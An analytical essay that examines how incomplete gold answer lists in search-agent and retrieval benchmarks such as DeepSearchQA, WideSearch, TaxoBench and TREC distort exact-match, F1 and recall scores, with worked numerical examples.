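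The line between debatable and clear answers is a matter of judgment. In a pilot for QUEST, Malaviya and colleagues had three annotators rate 905 question-film pairs. All three agreed on whether the film was relevant in only 61.4% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.43. Scales and colleagues rated the answers for the revision themselves, including answers from systems they had built. I see no sign that they favoured their own systems, but independent raters would probably have classified some of the 39 debatable answers differently.

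### Timeline-CronQuestion: one recorded answer per question

A more recent audit of a benchmark called Timeline-CronQuestion gives a much cleaner count of correct answers missing from the gold data. The benchmark's questions are about facts in a knowledge graph, each with a start and end date. In *Let the Agent Search*, Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that queries the graph repeatedly until it has an answer, then checked by hand the answers that had been marked wrong. On the simple questions, 371 of these 406 answers (91%) were factually correct but differed from the single recorded one.

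One question is who played for Burnley F.C. from 1960 to 1968. The recorded answer is Willie Morgan. The agent answered Andy Lochhead, and the scorer marked this wrong even though the graph lists Lochhead at Burnley for exactly those dates.

The likely cause is how a program generated the questions. *TimelineKGQA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. For a simple question, the program samples one fact from the graph, hides one part of it and asks for that part. The hidden part becomes the gold answer, even if other facts in the graph fit the question equally well. At most about 960 of the 2,400 simple questions in the test set ask for a person or thing rather than a date or duration. If nearly all of the 371 cases are among these questions, the agent gave a correct answer that was missing from the gold list to more than a third of them.

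Questions with one recorded answer are an extreme case of an incomplete gold list. If k answers are valid and the benchmark records one, the list's recall is 1/k. When a list omits one of ten valid answers, a perfect agent's precision falls to 90%, but when only one answer is recorded, an agent that gives a different valid answer gets no credit for the question. If Morgan and Lochhead were the only two valid answers, an agent that picked one of them at random would always be right but score 50% on average. Naming both wouldn't help, since the response has to match the recorded answer exactly. As long as the recorded answer is correct, measured accuracy can be too low but never too high, because an agent scores only by giving a correct answer.

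Crediting the 371 answers would raise the agent's official score on the simple questions from 0.831 to about 0.985. On the medium questions, which combine two facts, Lv and colleagues found the same problem in 226 of 1,012 errors. Crediting those would raise the score from 0.631 to about 0.71. The share of false errors is much higher on the simple questions because the agent makes few real mistakes there, at most 35 in 2,400 questions.

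The correction doesn't settle how the agent compares with others, because nobody audited the errors of Temp-R1, a rival agent that officially scored 0.960 on the simple questions. That score is surprisingly high for a test where so many questions have a second valid answer. Temp-R1's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, and the generator favours entities that occur often in the graph, so Temp-R1 may have learned which valid answers tend to be recorded. This is a guess that Lv and colleagues don't test.

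They also audited only the answers the scorer had marked wrong, and they had an interest in the result, since the agent is their own. They found a smaller number of questions where the recorded answer appears to be incorrect. An agent that repeated such an answer would get credit for it, and an audit of errors alone would never find that. Still, I trust the figure of 371 more than the estimate of a third for QUEST-LOFT, because the auditors kept the agent's answers fixed and anyone can check a verdict by looking up the fact in the graph. The benchmark's makers could also fix most of this easily, because a single query to the graph returns every player with the right club and dates.

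## DeepSearchQA and WideSearch: how a missing answer affects exact-match and table scores

People built and checked the gold lists for DeepSearchQA and WideSearch by searching the web, with no graph to query for a complete set of answers. Neither paper counts the valid answers that its gold lists omit, but both describe their checks and scoring rules in enough detail to work out how one missing answer affects each score.

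### Three reviewers for each DeepSearchQA prompt

An expert annotator supplied each of the 900 prompts and its gold answer. Three reviewers then researched the question without seeing that answer, and Gupta and colleagues compared the results. If they differed, a third phase settled whether the gold answer needed updating, the reviewer had made a mistake or the prompt was ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues removed the ambiguous prompts.

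A check like this should catch most omissions caused by haste. If each of the four people independently overlooks a given answer 30% of the time, all four overlook it only 0.8% of the time. But people who use the same search engines tend to overlook the same things. If one answer in twenty is on a page that none of the four would open, adding more reviewers who search the same way can't raise the gold list's recall above 0.95.

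Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a reviewer found a correct answer that the original annotator had missed, which would be the best evidence on this.

### A complete answer graded as hedging

DeepSearchQA sorts every response into one of four grades by comparing it with the gold list. In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent came first and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro second:

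| Grade | The response contains | Gemini Deep Research | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Exactly the listed answers | 66.09% | 65.18% |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every listed answer and at least one other | 10.30% | 8.12% |
| Partially correct | Some of the listed answers, with or without others | 13.66% | 12.57% |
| Fully incorrect | No listed answers | 9.95% | 14.13% |

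(The partially correct figures are what remains after subtracting the other three.) The leading agent's F1 was 81.90.

Suppose a question has ten true answers, but the gold list includes only nine. An agent that returns all ten is graded "correct with extraneous answers", while one that returns only the nine listed answers is graded "fully correct". Gupta and colleagues interpret the complete answer as hedging and describe the agent as "effectively guessing extra items".

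When the gold list is missing an answer, exact match marks the wrong agent correct, because a response can be fully correct only if it leaves out the answer that the annotators missed. A perfect agent's fully correct rate therefore equals the share of questions whose lists have no faults. F1 penalizes a complete response much less, and the agent with all ten answers still scores 0.947.

The leading agent's F1 is about 16 points above its fully correct rate. Gupta and colleagues call this gap the "Last Mile Problem" and attribute it to agents that miss obscure items or don't know when to stop. Complete answers that don't count as fully correct because the gold list is incomplete would also widen the gap, and the published scores don't distinguish them from real failures.

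The paper doesn't report how many of the extraneous answers were valid, but its figures limit how many responses can have been truly complete and correct. If no listed answer is wrong, every such response must fall into one of the top two grades, so they make up at most 76.39% of the leading agent's responses. The 66.09% isn't a lower limit, because some of those responses may be missing the same valid answers as the list.

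Another limit comes from the responses that contained every listed answer. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, only 9.9% of these also contained something else, compared with 13.5% for the leading agent and 21.0% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. So when GPT-5 found everything on the list, it added a valid unlisted answer at most one time in ten. Some of its extras were probably mistakes, such as Gupta and colleagues' example of naming both the winner and the runner-up when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. Gaps in the list that GPT-5 could easily find therefore can't have been very common on those questions, but this figure doesn't count gaps that GPT-5 also missed.

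Gupta and colleagues also report that the fully correct rate rises from 67.18% with one sample per question to 85.71% with eight. They don't explain how they combine the samples. If one exact match among the eight is enough, an agent facing a gold list that lacks a correct answer gets eight chances to omit that answer by accident and match the list.

### Exact match at 90%

Agents have improved a lot since January. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on the 71 DeepSearchQA questions that they had audited for CMASS, and it returned exactly the gold set on 90.1% of them. This score isn't comparable with scores on all 900 prompts, because the auditors kept only questions whose evidence they could find in their own document collection, and they reworded or otherwise changed 40 of the 71. With no search tool, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 70.4% of the 71 correctly from memory, which is more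 than the best agent scored on the full benchmark in January.

Still, small faults in the lists matter at scores in this range. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's lists omit a correct answer that the agent finds. Those lists account for about 15% of the agent's failures if its fully correct rate is 66%, and for half if the rate is 90%.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also report a relaxed score, which accepts any part of the gold set as long as the response contains nothing else. GPT-6.1 Sol reaches 93.0% on it. The relaxed score helps distinguish incomplete answers from wrong ones, but it still rejects any response that includes a correct answer missing from the gold set. The complete set of correct answers therefore fails on such a question, even though a response giving only one of the listed answers would pass.

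### How annotators built WideSearch's gold tables

WideSearch has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, which annotators adapted from real user queries. An annotator searched the web exhaustively to compile a gold table for each question. Wong and colleagues then removed questions that a language model could answer from memory and those that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages.

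In the last stage of building WideSearch, the researchers ran a commercial search system on each question and had both the scoring program and human experts rate its response. If the two ratings agreed less than 95%, they revised the task and its gold table. This is a good way to find matching failures, but it would reveal a missing row only if the system happened to return that row and the expert checked it against the web instead of the gold table. The paper doesn't say which one the experts used.

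Wong and colleagues also say that multiple annotators built the tables through several rounds of searching and cross-checking, and that a group working this way can reach a success rate of nearly 100%. This figure shows that the process is repeatable, but it can't show that the gold tables include every row, because the same kind of process produced them.

### One missing row in a table of sixteen universities

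To score a response, the program first matches the response's rows with the gold rows by a key, such as the name of a university or the date of a concert. It then compares the cells of each matched pair using exact match, a numerical tolerance or a judge model, depending on the column. One wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong in row F1 and the whole table count as a failure in the success rate, but item F1 counts only that cell as wrong.

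One WideSearch question asks for the minimum grade average for master's programmes in civil engineering at the eight Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. The answer has 16 rows and four columns (country, university, alliance and grade), which makes 64 cells. Suppose the gold table lacks one of the Australian universities and an agent returns all 16 rows correctly. The four cells of the extra row count as false positives, and there are no false negatives because the agent found everything in the gold table.

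| Gold table | Agent returns | Row F1 | Item F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 16 rows | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| One row missing | All 16 rows | 0.968 | 0.968 | No |
| One row missing | The 15 listed rows | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| One cell wrong | All 16 rows | 0.938 | 0.984 | No |

A missing row lowers row F1 and item F1 equally, since every row has the same number of cells. If the gold table instead has a wrong cell, the agent's correct row no longer matches, so it counts as a false positive and the gold row counts as a false negative. A missing row lowers row F1 about half as much as a wrong cell does, but lowers item F1 about twice as much. The faults to look for when auditing these tables therefore depend on which metric ranks the agents.

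An agent that makes mistakes loses less on average. Suppose it returns all 16 universities but gets only eight rows entirely right, for a true row F1 of 0.50. If the row missing from the gold table is one of those eight, row F1 falls to 0.45. If it is one of the others, row F1 rises to 0.52, because the agent still has eight correct rows but the gold table has 15 rows instead of 16. The average loss is 1.6 points, half of what the perfect agent loses.

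Missing gold answers lower the success rate most on long tables, which are common in WideSearch. Its featured example asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, and has a gold table of 533 rows. If the annotators had missed a single concert, an agent that returned the full list would get a row F1 of 0.999 and a success rate of zero.

If each true row independently has a 1% chance of being absent from the gold table, a table with 100 true rows is complete only 37% of the time. A perfect agent would fail almost two thirds of such tables, while its row F1 would stay at about 0.995. Real omissions probably cluster in a few badly researched tables, which would leave more tables complete. Even so, unlike F1, the success rate on long tables is reliable only when the gold tables are nearly faultless.

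Wong and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each question. Counting only the best attempt for each question, they found that item F1 came close to 80%, but fewer than 20% of tables were fully matched even once. They conclude that getting every cell right is extremely hard. That difficulty surely explains part of the result, but a gold table with a missing row can be matched only when the agent omits the same row, and an agent that rarely does so may fail on every attempt. An audit could sensibly start with the tables that no attempt matched.

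### When the F1 ceiling would start to matter

If the gold list has recall g, a perfect agent's F1 is 2g/(1 + g). A perfect agent would therefore score F when g = F/(2 − F). The table below applies this formula to some of the best published scores. *Ko-WideSearch* has the same format as WideSearch, but its "item F1" measures only whether the agent found the right rows, so the table labels it membership F1.

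| Benchmark and metric | Best score | g at which a perfect agent would get this score |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, row F1 (2025) | 38.5 | 0.24 |
| WideSearch, item F1 (2025) | 62.2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSearchQA, F1 (January 2026) | 81.9 | 0.69 |
| Ko-WideSearch, row F1 (June 2026) | 53.7 | 0.37 |
| Ko-WideSearch, membership F1 (June 2026) | 94.6 | 0.90 |

Both WideSearch scores come from a multi-agent system running on Claude Sonnet 4. *Table-as-Search*, which has agents track their search in a database table, reported similar results in February 2026. Its system, using the same model in non-thinking mode, reached a row F1 of 36.7, an item F1 of 60.5 and a success rate of 3.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models would very likely do better.

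The ceiling can't have limited any of these WideSearch scores unless the gold tables lacked more than half of their rows, which seems unlikely after that much checking. Smaller gaps would still have lowered the scores. If omissions are random and gold-list recall is 0.9, an agent that returns the same number of rows as the true table loses about 5% of its F1, or about two points at a row F1 of 40.

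On *Ko-WideSearch*, the average membership F1 of 94.6 is close to the highest score that incomplete gold lists would allow. If the lists contained less than 90% of the correct rows, an agent could reach this average only if it tended to miss the same rows as the lists. If they were 95% complete, a perfect agent would score about 97.4, which leaves less than three points of measurable improvement.

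An incomplete gold table always makes recall look better relative to precision than it really is. Within one table, measured recall divided by measured precision equals the number of rows the agent returned divided by the number of rows in the gold table. The true ratio is lower because it divides by the number of rows in the complete table, which is larger.

This supports one of Wong and colleagues' main conclusions, that inadequate recall is the primary bottleneck for the agents they tested. They found recall well below precision (36.1% against 43.7% by rows for the multi-agent system on o3). Gaps in the gold tables can't have caused that difference, and correcting for them would widen it.

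The opposite holds for *Ko-WideSearch*. GPT-5.5 had a membership precision of 85% and a recall of 86% on a subset of its runs, and *Ko-WideSearch* concludes from such balanced figures that agents don't systematically invent or drop members. This conclusion depends on the gold lists being complete. If they lacked a tenth of the true members, the same figures would mean that GPT-5.5 returned about a tenth too few.

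### Closed sets in Ko-WideSearch

The simplest way to avoid gaps is to ask only about sets with a clear boundary. Each of the 228 questions in *Ko-WideSearch* asks about a closed, finite set, such as the teams in a league season or the winners of an election, and a main web page determines which items belong in each table. One question asks for the low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026, of which there are nine.

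An agent built each gold table, and a second agent then listed the members again from the question alone. The table passed if the F1 between the two lists was above a threshold. The paper calls this a proxy for completeness, which is fair, because a table with a missing member can still pass. If the first agent found nine members and the second found those nine plus a tenth, the F1 would be 0.947, above a threshold of, say, 0.9. Both agents can also miss the same member. A native speaker checked a sample of the tables for completeness, among other things.

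GPT-5.5's precision and recall are almost equal here, which offers some reassurance that the gold lists aren't missing many members that strong agents can find. If they were, those agents would return more rows than the list has, and their precision would fall below their recall. As with GPT-5 on DeepSearchQA, this comparison can't detect members that everyone missed.

The method excludes most of what makes exhaustive search difficult. A question like "which companies sell this kind of product to small hospitals" would never enter the benchmark, because no page lists the answers. Once a page lists the members, finding them is easy, and the remaining work is filling the cells. This partly explains the main finding of *Ko-WideSearch*, that agents recover the set but not the full rows. Membership scores even rise on the hardest tier, where 30 of the 45 tables are about sports seasons that anyone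 can enumerate systematically.

### Audited sets in CMASS

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried to establish that the answer sets of existing questions were complete. An agent they call the hunter searches for missing answers, with up to 50 results per query, and may use the live web to find leads. Another agent verifies what the hunter finds, and one of the researchers makes the final decision.

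About 35% of the reasoning steps behind the audited sets and totals rule out a plausible candidate. For each candidate that came up in an audit, someone has used evidence to decide whether it qualifies. The audit doesn't guarantee that every candidate came up, unless a document or a fixed set of candidates establishes that. The auditors' search tool ranks documents by shared keywords, so their queries could all miss a qualifying candidate described in unusual words.

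GPT-6.1 Sol failed seven of the 71 DeepSearchQA questions, but it got six of those seven right when the researchers gave it the supporting documents directly. This shows that the gold answers follow from the documents, but not that the gold lists are complete. The auditors had selected the documents to support the gold answers, so a correct answer they didn't know about would be unlikely to appear in them.

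Only 71 of DeepSearchQA's 900 questions remained after the audit, and only 31 of those kept both their wording and their answer. Most of the other 829 were probably excluded because the collection lacked evidence, so their exclusion doesn't show that their gold lists are faulty. One question asked for the months between 2020 and 2023 in which a US gasoline price series met some condition. The gold answer included August and September 2023, but the collection had data only up to April of that year. The auditors couldn't drop months known to belong in the answer just because the evidence was missing, so they limited the question to 2020–2022. This approach excludes questions about poorly documented or recent facts, which are often the ones for which people need a search agent.

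### A fixed world in Total Recall QA

Questions in Total Recall QA, one of the benchmarks that CMASS draws on, have numerical answers computed over a complete set, such as a count. The benchmark pairs a fixed collection of documents with a knowledge base, and the answers are derived from the entities in that base. For some tasks, which use synthetic shopping data, the makers know N because they generated the data, but nobody needs the answers outside the benchmark.

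For its questions about the real world, the guarantee covers only what the knowledge base contains. One question asks how many siblings of Louisa May Alcott also had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The gold answer is 2, for two sisters. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a document that mentions a brother who lived for two days, so the correct answer to the question as written is 3. They changed "siblings" to "sisters" in the question and kept 2 as the gold answer.

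Scoring a total instead of a list makes such gaps lower the score more and harder to notice. An agent that found the brother would answer 3 and get no credit, although two of the three it counted were on the gold list. An auditor would see only a number that looks like a miscount, with no extra item to check.

Errors can also cancel out. Another question counts the US states that meet one condition on their geographic centre and another on their lowest point. Its gold answer of 8 wrongly included Kentucky, so the auditors corrected it to 7. If the makers had also missed a state that qualifies, the total would have been right and the errors would have stayed hidden. The format also excludes questions whose facts are not in the knowledge base, and it does not serve users who want the names as well as the number.

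### Expert judgment in Table-as-Search

All of these methods narrow the range of questions. The business benchmark in *Table-as-Search* instead keeps open-ended questions. It has 20 e-commerce queries, such as finding merchants that meet strict criteria. Experts annotate what the systems return, so a valid answer can earn credit even if nobody knew about it beforehand.

For the information in the cells, the paper reports only precision, which experts can judge without knowing the true set. For the candidates, it reports F1, which requires a reference list. Precision is then as accurate as the experts' judgment, but recall can still be too high if the reference list lacks merchants that the systems also missed.

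This approach allows almost any kind of question but limits how many a benchmark can include. The paper justifies the benchmark's small size by the high cost of expert curation, but with 20 queries, a few unusual ones can decide a ranking. The expense also recurs, because each new system may return candidates that no expert has judged. If the experts add valid ones to the reference list, the older systems need new scores before anyone can compare them with the new one.

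## Literature search scored against papers' own reference lists

Scientific articles are a much cheaper source of gold lists than paid experts, because each one already includes a list of related work compiled by its authors. Many benchmarks give an agent the topic of an article or survey and use that publication's references as the gold list.

Authors don't choose their references at random, so the assumption that omissions are random probably fails here. When an agent finds a relevant paper that the authors didn't cite, the agent's measured precision falls. If authors and agents both favour prominent papers, they miss the same obscure ones, and measured recall is too high.

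### 250 papers and their references

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, used reference lists to score a search system and then tested the lists themselves. Their benchmark contains 250 computer science papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025, after the training cutoff of every language model they tested. The gold lists hold 9,204 citations, about 37 per paper. Citations of work outside arXiv don't count.

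Their pipeline first has a language model write ten search queries from the paper's abstract. It sends these to arXiv and to two large indexes of scholarly work, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It then collects the references of the papers it found, the references of those references, and so on to a depth of three. Finally, it ranks the whole pool. One ranking method uses embeddings from the Qwen3 model to measure how similar two texts are. In another, called debate, a language model argues for and against citing each candidate and then scores it. A third averages the two scores.

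Scored against the reference lists, the results in percent were:

| Method | Precision, top 20 | Precision, top 100 | Recall, top 20 | Recall, top 100 | Recall, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, unranked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| PaSa (earlier agent) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 27.8 |
| ScholarQA (earlier agent) | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 31.0 |
| Pipeline with debate | 9.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 39.9 |
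| Pipeline with both | 14.7 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 18.1 | 46.2 |
| Pipeline with embeddings | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 22.2 | 51.9 |

The comparison with the two earlier agents isn't quite fair, because they received only the abstract while the pipeline's rankings used the full text. Every version of the pipeline exceeds 80% recall when it returns 10,000 papers, whereas keyword search alone levels off at about 15%. But 80% of 37 citations is about 30 papers, so measured precision over those 10,000 is only 0.3%.

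Some of this recall may come from the query paper itself. Sahu and colleagues strip the bibliography from the text before a model reads it, but they don't mention excluding the query paper from the search results. If a keyword search returned it, the next step would add its entire reference list to the pool. The debate prompt has a rule for candidates that duplicate the query paper, which suggests this can happen.

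### Off-topic citations and relevant papers left uncited

To test the reference lists, Sahu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare each query paper's full text with the title and abstract of each paper it cites. The model scored each cited paper from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. A score of 60 means that the candidate covers significant aspects of the query paper's domain, and 40 means that it treats the subject only as a secondary element. For each query paper, GPT-OSS-120B also scored the same number of papers from the top of each ranking.

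| List | Mean score | Share scoring 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' references | 51.2 | 51.4% |
| Embeddings | 62.4 | 86.0% |
| Embeddings and debate | 62.4 | 87.8% |
| Debate | 45.6 | 62.1% |
| Keyword search, unranked | 17.3 | 2.3% |

Nearly half of the authors' citations score below 60, but most of these score 40, and only about a tenth of all citations score 0 or 20. This last group includes ImageNet, a general image collection cited by a paper on recognising the phases of surgery, and PyTorch, a software library cited by a paper on language-model safety. Both are normal to cite, but on a gold list for the topic they act as wrong entries and lower measured recall.

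The comparison favours the rankings, because the embeddings sort papers by topical similarity and the judge scores them on it, while authors also cite for other reasons. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cover only one aspect of citation quality, and they haven't checked the judge against human ratings. The gap between 51% and 86% therefore doesn't show that a program chooses better references than authors do.

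The reference lists do seem to lack many relevant papers. The embedding ranking's measured precision is 16.8% in the top 20 and lower further down, so in ranked lists of about 37 papers, the authors had cited at most about one in six. The judge accepted 86%, including about 25 papers per list that the authors hadn't cited. By the judge's standard, true precision is about five times the measured value.

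The scores also give a rough upper limit on the recall of the reference lists. The top 1,000 papers in the embedding ranking have a mean score of 47.9. Even if every relevant paper scored 100 and every other paper scored 40, the highest score that doesn't count as relevant, about 130 of the 1,000 would have to be relevant to produce that mean. An average reference list has about 19 papers that score 60 or more, so its recall would be at most about one in seven.

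Few authors would want to cite 130 papers. A score of 60 is a lenient standard for relevance, and a stricter one would reduce N and raise the list's recall. The size of the true set depends on the definition here as much as it did for the debatable films and books in QUEST-LOFT.

Sahu and colleagues also report that humans are 2.5 times as likely as the best rankings to cite a direct collaborator (5.13% of citations against about 2%). But their appendix defines this figure as counting pairs of papers that share an author, so it measures self-citation. For papers by the authors' collaborators, the shares are 7.0% for humans and 5.0–5.4% for the best rankings, a much smaller difference.

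Self-citation can't explain the low relevance scores, because self-citations score higher on average (56.1) than citations of the most distant authors (50.9). But it shows that authors' choices depend on more than relevance. It also counteracts the popularity effect, because authors list their own papers more often than the rankings include them, which slightly lowers the rankings' measured recall.

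### How a shared preference for prominent papers inflates recall

Suppose a topic has 100 relevant papers, 40 well known and 60 obscure. A paper's reference list includes 80% of the well-known ones and 20% of the obscure ones. A search agent finds 75% of the well-known ones and 25% of the obscure ones. Within each group, whether the agent finds a paper is independent of whether the list includes it.

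| | Well known | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| On the reference list | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Found by the agent | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Found and on the list | 24 | 3 | 27 |

The agent's true recall is 0.45, but its measured recall is 27/44, or 0.61. If it returned 60 papers, its measured precision is 0.45 instead of 0.75, and its measured F1 is 0.52 instead of 0.56.

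Recall within each group is correct in this example (24/32 and 3/12). Reporting recall separately for highly cited and rarely cited papers would therefore show whether an agent misses more of the rarely cited ones. Sahu and colleagues don't report this breakdown or any other test involving citation counts.

Their judge can't reveal the effect either, because it scored only papers that the authors had cited or that one of the search methods had found. Relevant papers that the authors and the search methods all missed make measured recall too high, and the judge never scored them. The study provides evidence for the first effect, as far as one trusts the judge, but doesn't test the second.

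The second effect is plausible because the pipeline has more ways to find a work that many related papers cite. A paper that nobody has cited can enter the pool only through keyword search, which finds few of even the listed papers. But some of the most prominent papers on the lists are about general tools such as PyTorch, and a search by topic tends to miss them. Prominence can therefore raise or lower measured recall, and the study's data don't show which influence is larger.

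Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ScholarQuest* that queries and answers taken from papers' "related work" sections may carry over citation biases. In their tests, agents looking for papers that applied a certain method to a well-known image dataset drifted towards popular benchmark papers. This is direct evidence that agents favour prominent work, but it comes from an analysis of selected failures, with no count of how often it happened.

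Pan and colleagues built their own gold lists by searching. For each query, they sent ten rewordings to three search services, followed citation links in both directions, and had language models judge the candidates. Their 1,111 queries have 49,162 different gold papers, while an earlier benchmark made from related-work sections has 2,009 for 1,000 queries. Part of this difference arises because they kept only queries with 5 to 200 answers. The agents they tested also search by keyword and follow citation links, so a paper with unusual wording and few citations could again be missing from both the gold list and the agent's answer.

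### Uncited alternatives in Earth-observation data

Citation lists can also serve as gold lists for dataset search. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn the abstract of each of 10,636 publications into two requests of the form "I want to ...". The gold list for a request contains the NASA datasets that the publication cites, an average of 2.24 from a collection of 8,058.

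Yu and colleagues name both effects as limitations. A paper on rainfall cites the dataset it used, so several other satellite products that might have served equally well count as false positives. The scores also reward systems for returning famous datasets such as MODIS and Landsat. Yu and colleagues say they limit the first problem by using only the most-cited publications. This may make the labels more reliable, but it doesn't add the missing alternatives, and it could make the second problem worse if highly cited papers mostly use famous datasets.

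They compared several ranking methods on the cited datasets. They also asked a language model whether each returned dataset measures the physical variable or phenomenon needed for the request. The neural scorer in the table is a small network trained on citations from other publications in the same collection. The fine-tuned encoder was trained on the same citations, but its training adjusts the text embeddings themselves.

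| Method | Recall of cited datasets, top 10 | Precision by the judge, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.108 | 0.185 |
| Neural scorer | 0.361 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.363 | 0.303 |
| Neural scorer and keyword search | 0.428 | 0.292 |
| Fine-tuned encoder and keyword search | 0.369 | 0.336 |

The neural scorer finds more than three times as much of the gold list as keyword search, yet the judge accepts no more of its top five. One would expect this if the scorer had mainly learned which datasets authors tend to cite. Yu and colleagues offer a partly different explanation, that the judge favours results that are broadly similar in meaning. They didn't check the judge against experts or report recall by dataset popularity. This result comes closest among these studies to a test of shared popularity bias, but it is inconclusive.

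The evidence for the first effect is stronger. The judge accepts an average of five datasets per request from the best method's top 20, more than twice as many as a publication cites.

Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the scores as an "upper-bound estimate" of ranking quality on mainstream data products, which would be right if popularity bias were the only distortion. But the true quality could also be higher than the scores, because a suitable alternative at the top of a ranking pushes the cited dataset down and lowers the score.

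### What 20.92% recall means in TaxoBench

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) takes its gold lists from 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. Each survey includes a taxonomy, a tree of categories into which its authors sorted the literature. The gold lists contain the 3,815 papers in these taxonomies, an average of 53 per survey. Seven commercial research agents received only the topic and had to find the papers and organise them.

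In the original test, OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, at 20.92%, with a precision of 29.29%. It listed an average of 35.4 papers per survey, of which 11.1 were on the gold list. Even if all the papers it listed had been on the gold list, its recall would have been at most 67%, so part of the shortfall comes from listing too few papers. Its recall also varied between runs, with a mean of 17.76% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points over three runs.

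The figure does show that someone who relied on o3 for a reading list would miss about four fifths of the papers the survey authors considered worth classifying. That is a serious failure if the aim is to reproduce an expert survey.

The measured recall of 20.92% doesn't show what share of the relevant literature o3 missed. Suppose each topic has 106 relevant papers, twice as many as the gold list. True recall would then be 10% if none of o3's 24 extra finds were relevant, and 33% if all of them were. If a topic has more than 169 relevant papers, the measured recall is certainly too high, because an agent that lists only 35 can't reach 20.92%. This may well apply to some of the surveys, since there are so many papers on language models.

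Zhang and colleagues conclude from the low precision that the agents retrieve mostly peripheral papers. They don't report checking whether the papers outside the gold lists are relevant, so some could be relevant papers that the surveys left out. Others may be too recent for the gold lists, which stop at each survey's publication date. Precision counts everything the agent returns, so a relevant paper from the following year counts as an error.

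An agent can also find the survey itself and copy its references, in which case it would miss exactly the papers the list misses. Yu and colleagues note a similar risk for agents that search the web for datasets. In TaxoBench, agents returned the source survey in 119 of 504 runs. Zhang and colleagues removed these surveys from the results and found recall unchanged, but that check can't detect papers copied from a survey's bibliography. Still, 77 of the 119 runs came from Qwen, whose recall was only 4.35%, and just four came from o3, so copying probably doesn't explain o3's lead.

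### When citation lists still rank agents correctly

The advantages of citation lists are largely practical. Yu and colleagues obtained 21,272 queries with answers from existing records, whereas their group's previous benchmark had 28. The labels come from people who used the datasets or read the papers. A fixed list also gives the same answer the same score every time, while a language-model judge may score it differently after an update. Sahu and colleagues note that citations also record methods and tools that the work depended on, which a judge reading abstracts can't recognise.

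Many users of a benchmark only want to know which agent is better, and a list with low recall can be enough for that. All agents are scored against the same list, so measured recall ranks them by how many listed papers they found. That number is the count of correct papers an agent found times q, the share of those papers that are on the list. If q is the same for all agents, the ranking is right even when the scores are far off.

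If q differs between agents, the better agent stays ahead only if it leads in correct papers by a larger factor than its rival leads in q. Suppose one agent finds 60 relevant papers and another finds 50. The second will rank higher if its q, the share of those papers that are on the list, is more than 1.2 times the first's. We can't rule this out from the scores alone. If the list has half of the true answers, we would need a gap of 100 percentage points in measured recall to rule it out, using the worst-case margin from the worked example, (1 − g)/g.

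Agents compared on precision or F1 should also return the same number of papers. At a fixed cutoff, such as the top 100, all three metrics rank agents on a question in the same order, because the agents differ only in how many listed papers they return. Without a cutoff, a thorough agent can rank below a cautious one, as in the worked example.

The rankings that Sahu and colleagues compared nearly meet these conditions, since they sort the same pool and have the same cutoffs. In the top 100, embeddings have the highest recall, followed by the combination and then debate. The judge's mean scores follow the same order (57.6, 53.8 and 39.8). In the top 10, the judge rates the combination slightly higher than embeddings. Citation recall therefore ranks these methods much as the judge does, although debate comes first on a separate measure of how many different topics the top 100 covers.

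In the Earth-observation results with keyword search added, the neural scorer leads on cited datasets, but the fine-tuned encoder leads according to the judge. Both methods learned from citations, but one system can still pick up more of the authors' citing habits than another, which raises its listed share. A benchmark shouldn't assume that two systems have the same q just because they had the same training data.

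TaxoBench shows how unequal list lengths can affect an F1 ranking. In a later test, Zhang and colleagues ran newer agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol listed 94.4 papers per survey. Its recall was 23.75%, higher than o3's in the original test, but its precision was only 13.73%, so its F1 was 17.40% against o3's 24.41%. The comparison is uncertain because the two tests used different prompts. The ranking could also reverse if the gold list is incomplete. If each topic had twice as many relevant papers as the gold list contains, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher true F1 once about 7% of the papers each agent listed outside the gold list were relevant.

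## TREC test collections: treating unjudged documents as irrelevant

Researchers in information retrieval have studied for decades whether an incomplete gold list can still be used to rank systems correctly. Much of their evidence comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an annual series of workshops that began in 1992. TREC publishes test collections, each with documents, search topics and a record of which documents are relevant to which topics. The known relevant documents serve as the gold list, and every unjudged document counts as irrelevant.

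### How pooling builds the list

For the earliest test collections, people judged every document for every topic, which is practical only when there are few documents. TREC used pooling instead. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe how it worked for the TREC-8 collection of 1999:

1. Forty-one participants searched about 525,000 documents, mostly news, for 50 topics. They submitted 129 runs, where a run is one system's ranked lists for all the topics.
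2. The organisers took the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of these runs. The union of these documents was the pool.
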